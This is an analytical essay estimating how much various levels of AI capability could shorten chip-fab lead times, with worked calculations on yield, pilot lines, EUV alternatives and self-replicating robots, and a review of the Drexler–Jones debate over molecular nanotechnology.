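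Some industry forecasts assume AI less capable than desk AI. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled people will limit growth. They consider a significant expansion plausible, but think manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to raise the world's cumulative computing capacity above 10³⁶ operations by 2034. Desk AI would relieve a shortage of engineers, and robot AI would relieve a shortage of technicians, so the shortage of skilled people would probably not limit growth at either level.

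*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that chips have helped make better chips for decades. The industry has grown faster than the world economy, but its growth hasn't kept accelerating. This is a useful precedent for AI that helps engineers, but a weaker one for AI that replaces them. The essay notes that AI may substitute for labor much more effectively than chips did.

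| Forecast | AI assumed | Conclusion about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Shiely | Less than desk AI, with engineers judging the results | Faster learning, with no figure for building fabs |
| Negele and colleagues | Less than desk AI, with skilled people still scarce | Significant but limited expansion by 2034 |
| Coleman | Desk AI, then humanoid robots as well | Capacity grows 20–30% faster than otherwise |
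| Altman | Robot AI | No timetable |
| Forethought, initial speed | Robot AI | Robots double in about a year |
| Forethought, maximum speed | Inventor AI | Robots double in days or weeks |

The blogger dnhkng expects a superintelligence to depend on human-run fabs for 10–20 years. This forecast doesn't fit any of these levels because it combines an AI far more capable than people with production technology that hardly improves.

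### How much would each level shorten the lead time?

Suppose a fab takes 48 months, close to the 45 that TSMC's first Arizona fab took from groundbreaking to volume production. Chipmakers don't publish a breakdown of this time, so for illustration, assume that 9 of the 48 months are desk work, 21 are physical labor and 18 are waiting for processes and suppliers. Waiting includes the time test wafers spend in the fab and the time crews spend waiting for tools.

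If desk work takes *D* months, labor *L* and waiting *W*, and AI speeds them up by factors of *d*, *l* and *w*, the lead time is

*D*/*d* + *L*/*l* + *W*/*w*.

The last column of the table applies Ord's point about feedback loops. It shows the factor by which each round of fab building must multiply capacity for capacity to double every year.

| What gets faster | Calculation in months | Lead time | Growth needed per round |
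|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 + 21 + 18 | 48 months | 16 times |
| Desk work, 10 times | 0.9 + 21 + 18 | 40 months | 10 times |
| Also labor, 3 times | 0.9 + 7 + 18 | 26 months | 4.5 times |
| Also waiting, 3 times | 0.9 + 7 + 6 | 14 months | 2.2 times |

Desk AI alone therefore saves about eight months. If AI instructions also made human construction workers twice as productive, as Forethought thinks possible, the lead time would fall to about 29 months without any robots.

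Robots make a large difference, but even if they did all the physical labor instantly, the fab would still take 19 months. To finish in under a year with labor three times as fast, the builders would have to cut the waiting from 18 months to about four. Finishing in six months would also require even faster labor, because desk work and labor at that speed take almost eight months by themselves.

Other splits give different results for robots:

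| Desk work / labor / waiting | Desk work 10 times faster | Also labor 3 times faster | Also waiting 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 21 / 18 | 40 months | 26 months | 14 months |
| 5 / 25 / 18 | 44 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| 18 / 18 / 12 | 32 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 9 / 30 / 9 | 40 months | 20 months | 14 months |
| 9 / 9 / 30 | 40 months | 34 months | 14 months |

The split with five months of desk work fits Coleman's estimate that AGI would save three to six months. If robots are added but the waiting time stays the same, the results range from 20 to 34 months. They get close to a year only if the waiting time also shrinks. Anyone who expects fabs to be built in months therefore has to explain how it would shrink.

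Some of the reduction in lead time needs no new technology. Suppose 8 of the 18 months are spent waiting for suppliers and 10 waiting for test wafers. Robots in the suppliers' factories might cut the wait for suppliers to under 3 months, and better choices of experiments might halve the wait for test wafers. The lead time would then be about 16 months with today's manufacturing methods, though only after the suppliers had expanded. Going much lower would take faster process steps or far fewer test runs, which would mostly have to come from inventor AI.

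The calculation also leaves out any overlap between the parts. In a real project they do overlap, so a building finished sooner may have to wait for its tools. Suppose 15 of the 21 months of labor come before the tools go in, and the tools, ordered on the first day, take 15 months to arrive. With faster desk work and labor, the building would be ready after six months, and the crews would wait another nine for the tools. The lead time would be about 35 months instead of 26, unless the company had ordered the tools before the project began.

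### Ways round the slow steps

A company in a hurry doesn't have to do everything TSMC does, only faster. It could also avoid some of the slow steps.

The AI could accept a poor yield and run more wafers. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 to process and has room for 60 large AI chips.

| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Processing cost per working chip | Wafers needed, compared with 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
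| 80% | 48 | $417 | 1 times |
| 20% | 12 | $1,667 | 4 times |
| 5% | 3 | $6,667 | 16 times |

Leading AI chips have sold for tens of thousands of dollars, so even a yield of 5% could be profitable. Accepting low yield is a sensible way to get some chips out of a new fab early, but a year at 20% yield produces only as many chips as three months at 80%. At 20% yield, the company needs four fabs, with four sets of EUV machines, to match one fab at 80%, so an industry that is short of EUV machines can't grow quickly this way.

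Older processes avoid EUV. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, was made with a 7-nanometer process that doesn't need it. If an older process gave a third as much computing power per wafer, and its chips used three times as much electricity for the same work, the company would need three times as many wafers and three times the power supply. It would also need many more immersion machines, because they have to print the finest layers in several passes.

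New fabs for older chips still take years to build. TSMC's in Kumamoto took 32 months. But many older fabs already exist, and an AI company could outbid carmakers and appliance makers for their wafers. It could then increase AI chip production within months of finishing a suitable design, but only until AI chips used all of those fabs' capacity.

Running many pilot lines at once would speed up learning. Suppose a new process has three problems, and engineers can't see the next one until they solve the current one. Each attempt takes 14 weeks and has a 50% chance of success. If *k* lines try different solutions at the same time, each problem takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.5^*k*) rounds.

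| Pilot lines | Average rounds for three problems | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 84 |
| 2 | 4 | 56 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 45 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 42 |

The second line saves 28 weeks, and the next two together save about 11 weeks. Further lines save almost no time, and each needs a nearly complete set of scarce tools. The calculation also assumes that a solution found on one line works on the others, but small differences between tools can prevent that.

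A company could also build factories before their process is ready. The structure of a leading-edge fab costs about $5 billion, so at 10% interest, leaving it empty costs $500 million a year. Leaving a fully equipped $20 billion fab idle for a year would cost $2 billion in interest, plus $3 billion if its $15 billion of tools lost a fifth of their value. Buyers who badly need chips might be willing to pay this. But the process might turn out to need different tools, and other fabs couldn't use the EUV machines installed in the idle one.

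Building ahead would help most if companies started before desk AI existed. If they didn't, the AI could still start many buildings at once for processes it expected to have later, but it would have to wait for them to be built.

### Could AI replace EUV?

Several alternatives to EUV already exist in some form. One is an electron beam that draws the pattern directly on the wafer, but it is slow. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 700 trillion squares 10 nanometers wide. At 10 billion squares a second, one beam would need about 20 hours for a single layer, while ASML's current EUV machine prints about 230 wafers an hour. Matching that rate would take roughly 4,500 beams.

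Canon sells nanoimprint machines, which press a pattern into a soft film like a stamp. They don't need EUV light, but a speck of dirt or a scratch on the stamp can spoil the same spot on chip after chip. Musk's free-electron lasers would replace only the light source, so a fab would still need the mirrors and the rest of the machine.

Inventor AI might solve these problems or find a method nobody has considered. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a project like ASML's 17-year development of EUV would take about 20 months. Companies would then have to build the new machines in large numbers and qualify them for production.

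MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up progress less in fields where research needs expensive or slow experiments, and chipmaking seems to be one. But they also argue that AI could learn far more from each experiment by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best experiments and analyzing the results.

How far thinking can replace experiments depends on the model. One model multiplies thinking by physical inputs, so enough thinking can compensate for any shortage of experiments. In that model, 3.7 times as much extra thinking makes up for having no additional equipment or physical labor. The lead-time formula instead adds up the time each part takes, so no amount of thinking removes the wait for a wafer. Adding seems more realistic for a process that needs a fixed series of test runs.

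They also try a less favorable model, in which AI researchers run out of tasks to do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. In this model, even ten million times as many researchers speed up progress only about 13-fold, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear." This model is probably closer than the first to the problem of inventing a new chip process.

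### From fruit flies to factories

Forethought reaches its fastest doubling times by comparing machines with animals. Its argument has four steps:

1. Small things are quicker to build than large ones. They have more surface for their volume, so they can take in material faster.
2. Engineers will therefore design ever smaller machines, until tiny ones can build a very wide range of structures.
3. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks.
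4. Advanced machines could therefore eventually double in days or weeks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add duckweed, a floating plant that can double in less than 48 hours, and a bacterium that can double in under ten minutes. They say they aren't confident that the economy would grow this fast, since factories, unlike organisms, need planning permission. But engineers can accept a short-term loss to build something that will speed up growth later, which evolution can't do because it doesn't plan ahead.

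Forethought checks whether robots could get this fast before the Earth ran out of energy for them. It estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as people have made so far. If robots get cheaper with experience, as other products have, their doubling time would fall from a year to somewhere between a few days and less than a second.

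A doubling time of under a second is absurd for anything like a robot. It comes from extrapolating a cost trend over a billionfold increase in production, which is also a good reason not to rely much on the slower figures.

Even on Forethought's assumptions, growth this fast would take years to arrive. In the earlier example, where the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, robots reach a doubling time of about a week after some 17 doublings, or nearly six years. If there were 100,000 robots at the start, there would then be about 13 billion. If each needed one large AI chip, and each wafer yielded 48 working chips, they would need 270 million wafers, which is over 22 years of output from a Terafab at its planned 1 million wafers a month. The robots might manage with smaller chips, but fabs would have to grow almost as fast as robots unless someone found another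 way to make computers.

The comparison with animals shows that some replicators double in days, but a fruit fly only has to make another fruit fly. A replicating chip industry has to make pure silicon, mirrors, lasers, vacuum pumps and everything else that goes into its machines, so the comparison doesn't show that fabs can grow this fast. Forethought suggests that small machines could multiply first and then switch to building more complex ones, perhaps on instructions from an AI. This would solve the problem if it worked, but the growth of fruit flies isn't evidence that it can.

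Some evidence from biology also counts against the conclusion. Populations of the more complex organisms in these examples take longer to double, from ten minutes for a bacterium to six weeks for a rat, about 6,000 times as long. People are the only organisms known to have made chips, and even a fast-growing human population takes around two decades to double. That isn't a fair estimate for machines, which don't need years to mature and can copy each other's software, but the answer depends heavily on which organism we choose.

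For the same reason, we can't infer a maximum speed for machines from how fast animals reproduce, although Forethought treats replication in days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. Engineers might build machines that replicate faster than animals, or they might never build one that is both as fast as a fruit fly and able to make chips.

### Is the necessary nanotechnology possible?

The idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule owes much to the engineer Eric Drexler, who published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He imagined tiny factories made of hard materials such as diamond, with gears and bearings that move reactive molecules into place. He argued that blind evolution had already made molecular machines in cells from soft materials, so engineers with better materials should be able to do better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also uses cells as proof that some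 atomically precise manufacturing is possible, and lists semiconductors among the things such manufacturing could print.

Richard Jones, who writes Soft Machines, criticized Drexler's approach in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). He argued that familiar machine designs stop working well when engineers shrink them to a few nanometers, for three reasons. Liquids resist movement much more strongly at that scale. Molecules constantly hit the machine and shake its parts (Brownian motion), so the parts can't fit together precisely. And surfaces attract each other so strongly that moving parts tend to stick.

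Cells use these conditions, because random motion brings molecules together and their sticky surfaces help them assemble themselves. Jones concluded that biology is evidence for soft machines that resemble cells, and that Drexler's hard machines are "least likely to deliver results". In a comment reprinted in *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009), he said his book *Soft Machines* refuted biological arguments for Drexler's designs. He held a similar view in a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2014), where he was more optimistic about soft approaches such as building with DNA.

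This criticism also weakens Forethought's comparison. Fruit flies and duckweed grow quickly by using soft molecules in water, whereas chips are hard and dry and need extremely pure materials. In his debate with Drexler, published in C&EN's *Nanotechnology*, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley similarly argued that enzymes work in water and that living things can't make a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his machines, unlike enzymes in water, would hold the reacting molecules in position mechanically. That answers Smalley's point about water, but it also makes the growth rates of living things weak evidence about how fast Drexler's machines could multiply.

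Jones doesn't claim that Drexler's machines are impossible. IEET, a technology think tank, quotes him as saying that his objections aren't "a definitive proof", only signs that the work will be much harder than its supporters suggest. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he also criticizes both sides of the debate. He says that many opponents don't bother to give serious arguments, and that supporters often reply that Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems*, contains no known errors.

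Defenders have answered some of his objections directly. *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong discussion of a later article by Jones, includes several replies:

- Jones wrote that the surface of a tiny diamond crystal tends to turn into graphite. A commenter answered that adamantane, a piece of diamond structure with only ten carbon atoms and hydrogen on its surface, is stable enough to melt and crystallize again.
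- Microscopes with extremely fine tips have positioned atoms precisely at room temperature for decades, despite the shaking.
- Evolution can only find designs that it can reach through small changes, so there is no reason to think that cells are close to the physical limits.
- If a machine needs a vacuum or low temperatures, engineers can provide them inside the device. Another commenter objected that good vacuums are expensive and never perfect.

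The reply about vacuums is especially relevant to chips because fabs already do much of their work in a vacuum, including EUV lithography. Jones had written that machines limited to cold and vacuum would have almost no economic importance. That may be true of medical robots in the bloodstream, but a chipmaker could easily afford a machine that only worked in those conditions.

Jones also thought that manufacturing systems should be a small part of nanotechnology, compared with systems that handle energy, process information or treat disease. A supporter replied in Foresight Institute's *Debate with "Soft Machines" continues* that building any of those systems first requires better manufacturing. The supporter is clearly right about chip production.

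The reply about microscopes is weaker, because they move atoms precisely but slowly. If the working layers of a large AI chip cover 8 square centimeters and are one micrometer thick, they contain about 4 × 10¹⁹ atoms. A tip that placed a million atoms a second, far faster than today's microscopes, would need over a million years to make one chip. A billion tips working together would need about 11 hours. So the machines would have to make a huge number of tips before they could make chips at a useful rate, and nobody has built a machine of this kind that copies itself.

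Soft machines avoid this problem because many molecules assemble themselves at once, but some assemble incorrectly. If a self-assembled chip had 100 billion transistors and one in a million was faulty, it would have 100,000 faults. The chip could use spare parts to work around some of these faults, as today's AI chips do, but it would need far more spares than they have.

The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that Drexler's first paper on the subject proposed starting by engineering proteins. Inventor AI might likewise use soft machines to build the first hard ones. It would still have to learn how through experiments in laboratories that people or ordinary robots had built, so this technology is unlikely to speed up the first fabs after desk AI arrives. If the technology eventually worked, an AI might have no reason to build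 fabs with it, because machines that can place every atom could make processors directly. The time it takes to build a fab would then no longer limit the growth of computing power.
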